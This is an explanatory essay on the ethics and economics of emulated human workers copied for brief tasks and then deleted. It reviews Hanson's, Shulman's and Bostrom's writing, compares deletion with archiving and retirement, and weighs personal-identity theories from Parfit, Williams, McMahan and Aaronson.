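# Short-lived emulated workers that agree in advance to be deleted

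## What is a short-lived task copy?

A short-lived task copy is a copy of an emulated human mind that someone starts to do one job and stops for good when the job is over. The idea comes from speculation about whole brain emulation, which would run a particular person's mind as software from a detailed scan of their brain. Anyone with a spare computer could copy such a mind, as they can other software. Several writers have therefore expected that employers would copy a good worker many times, often for an hour's work or less, and then stop paying to run the copies. In some versions, the worker agrees to this before being copied. Such an agreement resembles assisted dying, where a doctor lawfully gives a patient, at the patient's request, a drug that ends their life or the means to take one. Assisted-dying laws set detailed conditions for a valid request.

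### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An emulation matches a system's outputs by carrying out the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory, or say that there was none.

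To build an emulation, researchers would record the activity of the living brain, map its wiring after death by slicing and imaging it, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), compares the job to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. If researchers model these units accurately and connect them as the scan shows, the person's memories and habits should carry over too.

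*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world where engineers can copy emulations easily but can alter them only through a limited set of tweaks, because brains remain poorly understood. An employer who wants an hour of bookkeeping therefore cannot extract just the bookkeeping skill, and has to copy a whole person with a past, plans, and very possibly a wish to go on living.

Emulations could also run at different speeds. A faster computer gets through the same brain activity in less time, and Hanson expects the cost of the hardware to rise roughly in proportion to the speed. Time as the emulation experiences it is usually called "subjective" time. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, would live through a subjective hour in 3.6 seconds of clock time.

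Nobody has emulated a human being. Researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in two animals, a worm and the fruit fly. The newest, described in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), has 172,433 simplified neurons with the wiring of one real fly, and it steered a simulated body round obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in its test arenas. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) puts human emulation a few decades off. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 will be an AI model that learns from the brain scans of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), so it won't model any particular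 person.

Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt that an emulation feels anything, but he added that it would act as if it did, so many others would believe it. The doubt hardly matters for predicting wages or output, because the emulation does the same work either way. It is decisive for questions of death and consent, because stopping a program that feels nothing kills no one. The puzzle about task copies assumes that they do feel.

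### Copying, saving and stopping

Suppose a computer running an emulation can save the emulation's complete state at a given instant, and another computer can load that state and continue running from it. Nearly everything in the debate follows from these two operations.

If the first computer keeps running when the second one starts, there are two emulations. They are identical at the moment of copying, which is called branching, and then diverge as they have different experiences. Both remember the same childhood and the same breakfast equally vividly. The "original" is the one that continues the old life, with its job and friends.

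The operator can also read out the state and store it without running it. A stored state experiences nothing. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to make such a backup at least every five subjective minutes. If an accident destroys the running emulation, the operator starts the latest backup, which wakes up believing that it is still the moment of the last save. A stored state does not wear out with use, so the operator can start any number of copies from it. A state kept for this purpose, such as that of a well-rested worker on a good morning, is called a template.

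A copy starts with the original's memories, but the original learns what the copy has learned since branching only if the copy writes it down or says it aloud. Merging the two sets of memories into one mind is conceivable, but Hanson thought it would have to wait until people understand the brain's organisation far better, and he expected the era he was describing to be over by then.

When a copy finishes its work, the operator can end, archive or retire it. Ending a copy means stopping it and keeping no record from which anyone could restart it. Archiving it means stopping it but keeping its final state, so that someone could restart it from the last moment of its task, even a century later. An archived copy experiences nothing while it is stopped, and if no one ever restarts it, its life will have contained exactly what an ended copy's life contains. Retirement, in this literature, means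 letting the copy go on living at a very slow speed, which makes it very cheap to run. At a thousandth of human speed, one subjective hour takes about six weeks. In Hanson's account, the main threat to a retired copy is that the civilisation running the computers may not stay stable for long enough.

Unlike the death of a person today, deleting a copy leaves everything it knew and was before the branching intact in the original. The deletion destroys only what the copy noticed and decided in the hour since, and whatever it had begun to feel about that hour. Some writers conclude that the copy has merely forgotten an hour, but that conclusion is much more contentious than the description it starts from.

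### Where the idea comes from

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* describes short-lived copies, though they are gamblers more than workers. He imagined making a copy for a venture that might earn a lot but would probably fail, leaving the copy without money to rent its computer. The computer's owner would then "evict" it. Many people would refuse such a bet because they would see the eviction as a death. Others would think it not much worse than being too drunk at a party to remember it. Hanson expected competition to favour the second group, since they would make more copies and earn more from them. Most of the essay is forecast, and its recommendations concern emulations in general, which he called "uploads". He thought governments should accept them, or at worst tax them, and should not try to hold them back or treat them as property.

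Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes the task copy in its full form. Shulman proposed regularly saving a worker's state to find when it performed best. Whenever a short job came in, the operator would start a copy from the best saved state, let it do the job and delete it at once, freeing the computer for the next fresh copy. He argued that "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, would outcompete workers who cared about their own survival.

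Consenting to deletion can also keep copies' loyalties predictable. If a copy runs for long enough, its values may change. Shulman wrote that members of a superorganism could "consent to deletion after a limited time", before any such change set in, so that every working copy would have the known loyalties of the saved state. He saw that this could give a permanent tyranny police whose loyalty never changes. He also saw that it could let countries that distrust each other police a treaty together, with teams of inspectors that regularly return to a saved state and carry no secrets home.

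The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". He describes it as a danger in a future where many powers compete and none is in control. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18*, emulations would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make one and turn it off later, which would in a sense kill a person. Competition might also select for minds that like living much as slaves do, and in the long run might leave an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

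Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) is the fullest treatment of the subject. Hanson calls an emulation an "em", and a "spur" is a copy that an em makes at the start of a workday and that retires or ends before the day is over. Many spur tasks take about a subjective hour, and spurs do most of the work in his imagined economy. He expects ems to see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the interviewer mentioned a reviewer who found the book's world hellish, and Hanson replied, "I'm not advocating for this world". He asks people to look closely at that world from the point of view of those who live in it before they reject it.

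None of the four works aims to recommend a workforce of people who last an hour. Shulman comes closest, because he thinks superorganisms might prevent something worse and suggests choosing and shaping the first emulations carefully so that whatever they form is benevolent. Even if Hanson is right that ems would not much mind the end of a spur, he has predicted an attitude that competition would have bred into them. That attitude would not show that the practice is right, since people have got used to things that were wrong.

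### Ines and her ten copies

Ines is an emulated auditor who runs at 1,000 times human speed. She agrees to let her firm make ten copies of her. Each copy will audit one client's account for a subjective hour, which takes 3.6 seconds of clock time, and send in a report. The firm will then delete the copy. Auditing suits this arrangement because the copy can read a client's private books and leave nothing behind except its findings. Hanson lists auditing among the uses of spurs.

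Everything goes to plan. No one has lied to Ines or threatened her, and for the copies it is an ordinary hour of work. By four seconds past nine, the firm has ten reports and has deleted the ten copies, keeping no record of their final states. Ines carries on. She has also lived through an hour, which she spent answering letters. She remembers none of the audits, so she would have to read the fourth copy's report to learn what it concluded about the fourth account.

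Each copy began with all of Ines's memories, including that of agreeing a moment before. When it saw an account in front of it, it knew it was one of the ten copies. For the next hour it was a competent adult who clearly understood what would happen at the end. Nobody asked it anything further, and the agreement did not provide for doing so.

The firm deleted the copies, as Ines had agreed, though it could have archived or retired them instead. Archiving them would have left ten states in storage, each of which could wake with a different audit fresh in mind. If the firm had retired them at a thousandth of human speed, each would have experienced eleven more seconds by noon, while Ines experienced 125 days.

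Has anyone died? And if someone has, did anyone's consent make it acceptable?

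## What is gained by ending the copies, and could it be had without ending them?

If storing her ten copies would have given Ines's firm everything it wanted, the firm would need some other reason to delete them. Writers on emulation expect short-lived copies to bring several gains, from rested workers to better-kept secrets. Nearly all of these come from stopping the copy, which frees the computer for something else, and archiving a copy stops it as completely as deleting it does. Deletion adds only that nobody has to pay to store the copy and nobody can wake it later to question it.

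### Fresh workers

Shulman's main economic point is that human output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and a sleeping worker produces nothing. He thought a firm that always started from its worker's best saved state might multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the firm lets one copy read up on the work, saves that copy once it knows enough, and starts further copies from that state for each short task. One copy of Ines could spend a day learning a client's accounting system, and fifty copies of that copy could then check one branch office each.

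Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* gives some of the figures behind his forecasts, including that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute. After an hour's work Ines would be 6% below her best and need six minutes to recover, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of her working day. Her evenings and nights matter far more, because Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and somebody has to pay for the computer during the other 12. A copy that runs only while it works halves the bill, and skipping the breaks brings the saving to slightly more than a factor of two.

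Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day and has nothing to carry over from one day to the next. The surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and the hospital saves its state in the morning. When a copy begins to tire, it finishes its current operation, the hospital deletes it, and a fresh copy takes the next patient, so no copy needs to sleep. Holidays work the same way. One emulation stays on permanent holiday, and every morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers almost nothing but leisure, and 99.9% of the workforce is always at work.

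The reviewer also mentions a way to give workers a holiday without ending any of them. The employer runs the worker a thousand times faster while the worker experiences a week off, so the worker returns to work ten minutes later. This saves time, but if hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, the holiday costs the same as it would at normal speed.

Bostrom adds that an employer could start copies when work comes in and switch them off when there is none. Like skipping sleep, this saves money because the employer doesn't pay to run idle minds. Neither saving requires deleting the copies, since a surgeon stored overnight uses no processor time. An employer facing a slack week might even prefer storage, since the workers it stopped on Monday know things about its customers that the template does not.

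Fresh starts also have a drawback, which Hanson counts against the saving he claims for them. The worker never learns from the job. After her copies had done a thousand audits, Ines would have improved as an auditor only by reading their reports. Merging the copies' memories into hers would solve this, but Hanson rules it out for the period he describes. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 18* suggested merging a copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting it, but didn't know whether anyone could do that. For ordinary work, merging would be the best option, because the firm would free the computer and keep what the copies learned. Without merging, the firm can let one of the ten copies carry on as the new Ines and lose what the other nine learned, or it can archive all ten in case someone later works out how to merge them.

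### Failed trainees and changed loyalties

Shulman expected even more from training. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods, test them all, and make the best performer the template for the next round. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. He expected most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it better at its job. The ability to delete the failures would be "essential", he wrote, because the experimenter needs the computers they run on for the next round. Hanson similarly says that emulations would want steady workers but trainees whose results vary widely, because an employer that copies only the best trainee loses little when the others do badly.

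Here too the experimenter wants the processor back, and archiving the failed copies would free it. Someone might also later learn to repair an archived mind that an experiment has damaged. Retirement could be the worst choice for a damaged copy, because it might spend a very long time ill. Retirement suits healthy trainees better. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, suggests that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at low speed. He thinks this might make some people comfortable with copying themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of learning a skill. He also warns that without strong protection for informed consent, such experiments could lead to an enormous amount of abuse.

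Shulman proposes ending copies before their values drift, but stopping them would be enough, since a copy in storage cannot act on its new loyalties. A retired copy might act on them if it kept the vote. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes in proportion to speed might be feasible. Under that rule, a million retirees running at a thousandth of human speed would together have as many votes as one worker running at 1,000 times human speed.

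Bostrom similarly points out that an employer could regularly reset workers in sensitive posts to a saved state. Anyone who bribed or persuaded today's guard would then have to start again with tomorrow's. This protection comes entirely from starting each day with a fresh guard, so yesterday's could be stored instead of deleted. Security staff might well prefer that, so that they could find out who had tried to corrupt the guard.

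### Would groups that accept deletion win?

Shulman argued that emulations would not be able to refuse deletion for long. He expected people to go on copying good workers until a worker earned just enough to rent the computer it ran on. Suppose a computer rents for $100 a day, and an emulation that insists on living through its nights produces $100 of work a day on it. A group whose members accept deletion gets $200 of work out of the same machine, so it can offer $150 in rent, which is more than the first emulation can pay. Shulman thought that under perfect competition even a modest advantage would push out workers who refused deletion.

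He doubted that laws against deletion would hold. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed deletion could soon outgrow those that banned it, which would then have to allow it too or submit to that country. He expected deletion to give an advantage in war as well. If a first strike would destroy an enemy but the enemy's reply would kill 90% of the attackers, people who fear death would hold back. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on new hardware, so it would find the loss "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

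Hanson replied in an Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubted that such groups would grow large or need such devotion, but he did not dispute that many copies would have short lives. He argued that values stay aligned well within one brain or team but much less well across a species or nation, and that keeping them aligned among copies adapting to different jobs could take a lot of resources. A group that relied on brief copies of one central emulation would also innovate less, since it could not easily combine what the copies had learned. The emulation that does best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist.

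Hanson argued that most of Shulman's gains are available through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and those who used their resources more efficiently often outcompeted the rest, though they did not share one another's values. Emulations could go further, Hanson wrote, because copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. Such a copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay. He conceded that competition would still favour emulations who accept these deals peacefully, but he thought that producing this acceptance would take much less selection than breeding loyalty to a superorganism.

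Neither argument depends on erasing anybody. Hanson's contract works once the landlord evicts a copy that cannot pay, and the landlord could store that copy's state. Shulman's groups win because they hand computers back quickly. A group whose members agreed to stop on condition of being stored would hand its computers back just as quickly, and would fall behind only by the price of the storage. Competition may also be slightly less tight than Shulman supposed. Hanson expects nearly all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which might leave room for a small extra expense but perhaps not for a large one. Whether the same gains could be had without ending the copies therefore depends largely on what the alternatives would cost.

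### The cost of retirement

Hanson allows spurs to retire instead of being ended. He thinks the cost of running an emulation should be proportional to its speed, at least from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

Suppose one hardware slot runs hour-long copies back to back at 1,000 times human speed. Each copy takes 3.6 seconds, so the slot gets through 24,000 a day. A copy that retires to a thousandth of human speed runs a million times more slowly than it did at work and costs a millionth as much. But the retirees accumulate, and after about 42 days there are a million of them, which together cost as much as the slot. After a year there are 8.8 million, and the firm is paying for almost nine slots' worth of retirees to keep one slot at work.

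Those 42 days are also how long a retiree takes to live through an hour. If cost is proportional to speed, an hour of experience costs the same whether it takes 3.6 seconds or six weeks, which is why the two periods match. Slower retirement spreads the same cost over a longer time in smaller payments. Giving every hour-long copy an hour of retirement therefore doubles the hardware cost of its task. Running the retirees at a millionth of human speed would put off the 42-day mark to 114 years, but each retiree would then need 114 years to live its hour.

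Retiring a spur is expensive relative to its work because spurs work so briefly. If a copy instead worked for a subjective year and then retired at a thousandth of human speed, its retirement would take a thousand calendar years to cost as much as its work had.

The calculation changes if the economy is growing. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, another review of the book, published in Reason, gives Hanson's baseline as an economy that at least doubles every month. If the number of slots also doubled monthly, most retirees at any moment would be recent ones, and the cost of running them would level off at about the cost of running the working slots. It would rise again whenever growth slowed. Even during fast growth, each task would cost about twice as much with retirement included. A spur that saves a factor of two would then save nothing, and one that saves a factor of three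 would lose half of its saving.

Copies with enough savings could pay to keep running slowly instead of being deleted. A Slate Star Codex review describes an emulation with $10 in savings, in a world where a year of computer time at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of human speed it needs ten cents a year, which its $10 earns at 1% interest, so it can run indefinitely. But at the same prices an hour-long task uses about one cent of computer time, so a copy made for that task would need savings of nearly 900 times what the task cost to run. The review also has a bleaker solution, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, whom they pick at random, disappear. Ines's ten copies could do that, but the firm would still delete nine of them, and the other would retire on ten times the money.

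The money might not buy much life. Hanson, quoted in Reason, thinks the era of emulations may last only a year or two before something very different replaces it. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience about nine to eighteen hours in that time.

Employers might still find retirement worth paying for. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a firm that arranges temporary copies and, at extra cost, offers retirement to a copy unwilling simply to stop. The retired copy moves to a slower community, where it finds retired copies of most of the important people in its life. Some people who would never agree to deletion might agree to retirement, so a firm that offered it could choose from more workers. How much this is worth depends on how scarce willing workers are. If one excellent auditor accepts deletion, the firm can copy that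 auditor as often as it likes and has little reason to recruit those who refuse.

### The cost of storage

Archiving a copy costs much less than running it, because a stored state uses no processor. Hanson thinks emulations can afford a backup every five subjective minutes, which for one worker at 1,000 times human speed would produce about 105 million saved states a year. If hour-long copies filled the same slot one after another, storing each one's final state would add 8.8 million a year, a twelfth as many, so emulations that can afford the backups can afford the archive too. The firm might also store only the differences between each final state and the template, as ordinary backup software does with files, though nobody knows how much of a brain's state changes in an hour.

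These figures rest on a guess about machines that do not exist. A worker might also overwrite its old backups, whereas stored task copies would accumulate, making storage a running expense like retirement, though probably a far smaller one. Ending the copies is the only option that costs nothing afterwards. That could eventually decide the matter in Shulman's perfectly competitive market, where the smallest saving counts, but probably not in Hanson's less competitive one.

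The firm might ask what it gets for the money, since it already has the reports and the template. Hanson, again in Reason, compares emulations with software, where erasing the last copy of a valuable program might be an enormous loss but deleting one copy that is a few hours old is usually "a rather small loss". That seems right as a description of the firm's property. But Hanson also notes that archived copies could show a court what somebody had known or intended. If the fourth client turned out to be a fraud, investigators could wake the fourth copy of Ines and ask whether it had suspected anything.

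Storing a copy, unlike deleting it, also lets the firm decide later whether to end it or retire it. Reason's reviewer imagines an emulation that spends most of its time in storage and wakes now and then to see what has happened. A copy that woke for one hour every six weeks would experience about as much time as a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, at about the same cost. The firm could store Ines's copies at four seconds past nine and decide years later whether to wake them.

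### Secrets that must not leave the room

A client whose books a copy had read might be horrified to learn that someone could wake it and question it. Hanson names counselling, auditing and law enforcement as work in which spurs could protect people's privacy. A police spur, for instance, could study someone's private information and report only the violations of law it found. Storing copies instead of deleting them weakens that protection, because a copy that can be woken to give evidence can also reveal secrets.

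In another post, *Bits Of Secrets* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes the idea to its limit. Suppose Ines wants to keep a colleague away from a party because the colleague's ex will be there, but does not want to reveal that the ex is in town. An operator copies them both into a sealed box, where Ines's copy explains the reason and the colleague's copy decides whether it is a good one. The operator then erases everything in the box, and the originals learn only "yes" or "no".

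Hanson also considers how the box could leak part of the secret, such as through how long the conversation took or which sources the copies looked up. So the box should run for a standard time, with sources that outsiders cannot see anyone using. Ines's copy might threaten the colleague instead of persuading them, so an independent judge could join them, with the power to make the box return "void". To save money, people might bet on what a box would answer and run only a small percentage of the boxes.

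Erasure matters here, unlike in the surgeon's case. If the operator stored the box, the two people inside would still remember the secret, and anyone who restarted them could ask for it. Ines and her colleague could encrypt the stored box and each hold half of the key, but someone might steal both halves, or a court might order them to open it. If they destroyed the key, nobody could ever restart the copies, so this would be another way of ending them.

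Many secrets go out of date, however, and this one matters only until the party starts. A client's accounts might stay sensitive for ten years, but an archived copy would not experience the wait, so the firm could keep it sealed until a date agreed with the client. Retirement inside the sealed box would also keep the secret, at the usual cost, provided the copies never spoke to anyone outside. Deletion is hard to replace when a secret never expires, or when the people it concerns trust nobody to guard the archive until it does.

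The risk of theft is another reason to keep as little as possible. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies, tortured into slave labour in hidden places. Storing final states adds little to that danger, because a thief who only wanted workers would do better to steal the template, which the firm keeps anyway. It endangers clients much more, because each final state contains information that the template lacks.

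Shulman's treaty inspectors are the strictest case. The joint teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and their messages would be public and kept short to leave no room for hidden signals. Each country also needs to be sure that no inspector who saw its defences survives anywhere the other side can reach, so returning the teams to a saved state is not enough by itself. Neither country can check this from outside, because a spare copy could be on any computer, so both would have to watch the deletion happen inside the program. They could instead guard an archive together in the same way, but they would have to keep guarding it for as long as either had anything to hide.

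## Is ending a copy a death or a few hours of lost memory?

Deleting Ines's ten copies may have killed ten people, in which case her firm killed them to save on storage and to reassure some clients. Or Ines may only have lost ten hours of memory, which would harm her no more than drinking too much at a party. Hanson expects emulations to take the second view, and his argument for it starts with the example of a party.

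### An evening that nobody will remember

In his 2017 TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson asked his audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that would stop them from ever remembering it. Towards the end of the evening, you could tell yourself that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of this, or that you will go on and just won't remember tonight. A short-term copy could likewise see itself as a new creature with a short life, and hate that, or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. Hanson predicts that copies will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

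Hanson went beyond this forecast about feelings when Michael Cerullo interviewed him for the Brain Preservation Foundation. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book "The Age of Em"*, Cerullo asked whether emulations might care a great deal about personal identity and share our idea of death, and whether the answer depended on what identity really is. Hanson replied that "There is no 'reality' of personal identity", and that within a wide scope we can choose what to see as "me".

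If Hanson is right about that, neither a copy that calmly expects to carry on as Ines nor a copy that dreads its ending is making a mistake. If the fourth copy, half an hour into its audit, came to think of itself as a separate person, Hanson could tell it that another attitude would be more convenient, but not that it was wrong.

The comparison to forgetting a party also fits a single deleted copy better than it fits years of daily deletions. Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Each day the plumber split into a thousand copies, each copy did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The plumber remembers about 14,600 hours of plumbing, and the other copies did about 14.6 million hours that nobody remembers. Those hours amount to nearly 1,700 forgotten years if all the copies share one life, or 7.3 million two-hour lives if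 they don't.

Someone who forgets a party can usually ask friends about it the next day. Hanson expects emulations to lose these second-hand accounts as well as their own memories. People would be annoyed if an emulation forgot what they had told its copy, so he suggests copying whole teams that work together and then end or retire together. If the whole team ends, no one who was there is left to describe what happened.

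### The traveller on the branch line

The philosopher Derek Parfit's theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) would support Hanson's comparison much better than the claim that we can choose does. Parfit imagined a machine on Earth that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button on Earth and feels as if it has travelled. Parfit asked whether the traveller should think of this as a fast way to travel or a way to die.

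Parfit thought that survival matters to us because of psychological connections between a person now and someone in the future. These connections include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping the same beliefs, desires and traits of character. Two people, or one person at two times, are "strongly connected" if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Overlapping chains of strong connection make up psychological continuity, so an old man can be continuous with a boy whose days he has mostly forgotten. In his view, it does not matter what causes the connections, so a scanner and a radio signal are as good as a living brain.

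Parfit's argument that this matters more than being the same person relies on another imaginary case. People can survive with only half of their brain working. Suppose surgeons moved half of your brain into a new body, and the person who woke up had your memories and character. You would have survived. Now suppose they moved each half into a different body, and both people woke up. They cannot both be you, because they are two different people. But each is connected to you just as the single survivor was, and Parfit thought it absurd that a second successful transplant should turn survival into death. He concluded that both people have whatever we care about in survival, even if neither of them is you.

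The branch-line case comes from the same chapters. The traveller has used the machine many times, but one day they press the button and stay where they are. An attendant explains that a new scanner records travellers without destroying them, and that their replica is already on Mars. A doctor then admits that the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, which will fail within a few days. The traveller talks to the replica over an intercom. The replica loves the traveller's family, has the same plans, and promises to finish the book the traveller is writing.

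Parfit called the traveller's remaining days a branch line because the main line of the traveller's life now continues on Mars. He concluded that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, since someone will be alive next week with nearly all of the traveller's memories and intentions. He admitted, though, that it is natural to think the prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death.

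Ines's copies are in a similar position, on a shorter branch line. But the traveller with the old body dies and the one with the new body survives, whereas the firm deletes the new copies and keeps the original. Parfit's theory gives this difference no weight, because it holds that the causes of the connections do not matter. The traveller is also unlucky, while Ines planned her branch lines, though whether planning helps depends on who made the plan.

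Parfit also tested his conclusion against forgetting, about 30 years before Hanson. He had taken a sleeping pill that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half of it. He wrote that he was on a branch line during that half-hour too, since he would never remember anything he thought or decided in it. If he solved a practical problem, he couldn't rely on forming an intention and had to write himself a letter, as he would to someone else, much as the fourth copy writes its audit report. He once found such a letter under his razor.

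Parfit acknowledged that he never overlapped with the man who woke up the next morning, whereas the traveller can talk to the replica. He replied that a mind could in principle overlap with itself. A student in an exam might split their mind for ten minutes, try a different method in each half, and then reunite the halves. Neither stream would be a different person who was about to die. Ines's firm could avoid the overlap by pausing her for the 3.6 seconds that the copies take. It would be strange if that pause decided whether ten people died.

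### Nobody wakes up

Hanson's drinker and Parfit both lost memories, but their brains kept working all night and they woke up the next morning. Nothing follows the copy's last moment, because Ines continues from the state saved at nine o'clock, not from the one that had just finished the fourth audit.

Ordinary forgetting also leaves more behind than it seems to. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked an amnesic patient known as H.M. to trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days without remembering that he had tried it before. A drinker who forgets a party may similarly wake up in a better mood or with a new dislike of one of the guests. Deleting a copy leaves no such traces. Parfit could accept this without changing his view, because he thinks psychological connections come in degrees, and the copy loses slightly more of them than the drinker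 does.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt that memory explains why a drinker survives a party he later forgets. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), he imagined being told that someone would torture him the next day. He then learns that before the torture he will forget the warning, then that he will forget everything else, and finally that he will have false memories of another person's life. None of this seems to remove the fear. If Williams is right, we expect to wake up after the party because the same brain goes to sleep and wakes up, however much it has forgotten. A deleted copy has no brain that wakes up, so the comparison with the drinker would not support the idea that the copy survives.

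I think the main weakness in Hanson's argument is the comparison between a deleted copy and a drinker who forgets a few hours. Under almost every theory of personal identity the drinker survives, so the example cannot help us choose between theories that differ on whether the copy does.

### If a person is one continuing thing

Many people believe that a person is a particular thing that lasts through time, and that a replica, however similar, is a different thing. Some philosophers think a person is a living human animal, and others think a person is a soul or a brain that stays able to support consciousness. On these views, the traveller on the branch line dies, and the replica's promise to finish the book, though kind, doesn't change that.

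It is harder to say what continues over time in an emulation, since there is no animal. If it is the computer, an emulation dies whenever it moves to another machine, and Hanson expects emulations to travel by sending themselves between machines at the speed of light. If Ines moved last week, she is a few days old and has someone else's memories. If it is the running program, each copy begins at the branching and ends 3.6 seconds later by the clock, so the firm has killed ten people. But then an emulation who wakes from a five-minute-old backup after a computer failure is also a new person. So is one who pauses for a night, unless a program can stop and still be the same program when it restarts. If it can, it is hard to see why it has to restart on the same machine.

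Someone who thinks survival requires a continuing thing can accept all this and conclude that emulations die far more often than they notice. This view is consistent, but it makes deletion only one of many ways to die, and not obviously worse than an ordinary journey. Someone who thinks that Ines survives her journeys and backups is already relying on psychological connection. They could still hold that a person goes wherever the program goes without branching, and that a copy becomes someone new once there are two. David Lewis held instead that two people had shared the one past all along, which matters more for deciding who consented.

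### What the copy would have gone on to

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that how bad a death is for the victim depends on how good the lost future would have been, discounted by how weakly the victim, at the time of death, would have been tied to it. A newborn has no plans and would remember nothing of its present life, so its ties to the adult it would have become are weak. A 20-year-old's ties are strong, so dying is worse for them. On the simpler view that a death is as bad as the life it prevents would have been good, the newborn's death would be worse because the newborn loses more years, which most people don't believe.

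A task copy that has existed for an hour resembles the 20-year-old. It has Ines's memories, affections and half-finished plans, and if the firm let it keep running, it would be as closely tied to its life a week later as she is to hers. So on McMahan's account, ending the copy could be about as bad for it as ending Ines would be for her. Its age makes no difference, because the ties come from the memories it started with.

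The firm might object that the copy had no next week to lose, because nobody was going to pay for its computer. McMahan discussed a similar problem in an earlier paper, *Death and the Value of Life* (1988). A soldier shoots and kills a 20-year-old cavalry officer. If he had missed, another soldier would have killed the officer a few seconds later. Compared with that alternative, the officer loses only a few seconds, yet dying at 20 seems a great misfortune whichever bullet causes it. The firm's objection is weaker still, because the firm itself chose both to delete the copy and not to pay for it to keep running.

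A better objection is that Ines's future is also the copy's. If the copy's ties to Ines's next week count, it loses an hour's worth of them and keeps the rest. McMahan would not count them, since he thinks that rational concern for one's own future depends on the same brain continuing to work. But his way of measuring the loss would work whether or not they count. Parfit and McMahan both measure ties to the future, but they disagree about whether Ines's future can be the copy's own when the copy is connected to it only through Ines as she was at nine o'clock.

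### Last copies and spare copies

Other writers start from what the world loses. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether it would be acceptable to "murder" an emulation by deleting its file. He proposed a rule against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". Under this rule, destroying something is worse the more valuable it is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Aaronson wanted one rule to explain why it is wrong to commit murder, hunt a species to extinction or burn the Library of Alexandria. The rule makes deleting the last copy of an emulation murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from backup, so deleting it "seems at worst like property damage".

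The rule lets Aaronson avoid asking whether emulations are conscious, which he regarded as a great advantage. But it also means he considers only what other people lose, so the rule is not enough for someone who assumes that the copies can feel and asks what deletion does to them.

Even on Aaronson's terms, a backup of Ines from nine o'clock does not fully replace the copy, because it lacks the hour the copy spent on the audit. The loss is small, since the firm could run another copy through the same audit and get much the same thoughts. The exception for owners is also hard to apply, because Aaronson does not settle whether Ines or the copy owns that hour.

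The argument is simpler when the copies never diverge. In an online post, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagined that our world is a simulation running in sync on 100 computers. The operators are running out of money. They can shut down 99 of the computers, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options leave one computer running on average, so someone who values each copy separately and adds up the values should be indifferent. Dai preferred to shut down the 99, and guessed that most people would too. This preference suggests that extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives.

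Dai had no theory to justify this intuition, and the puzzle does not directly apply to Ines's copies. One reader replied that the puzzle goes away once copies can diverge, and the ten auditors diverged as soon as they opened their accounts. Another reader suggested that spare copies matter only to the extent that the information in them differs. On that view, losing a copy would again be roughly the same as losing its hour.

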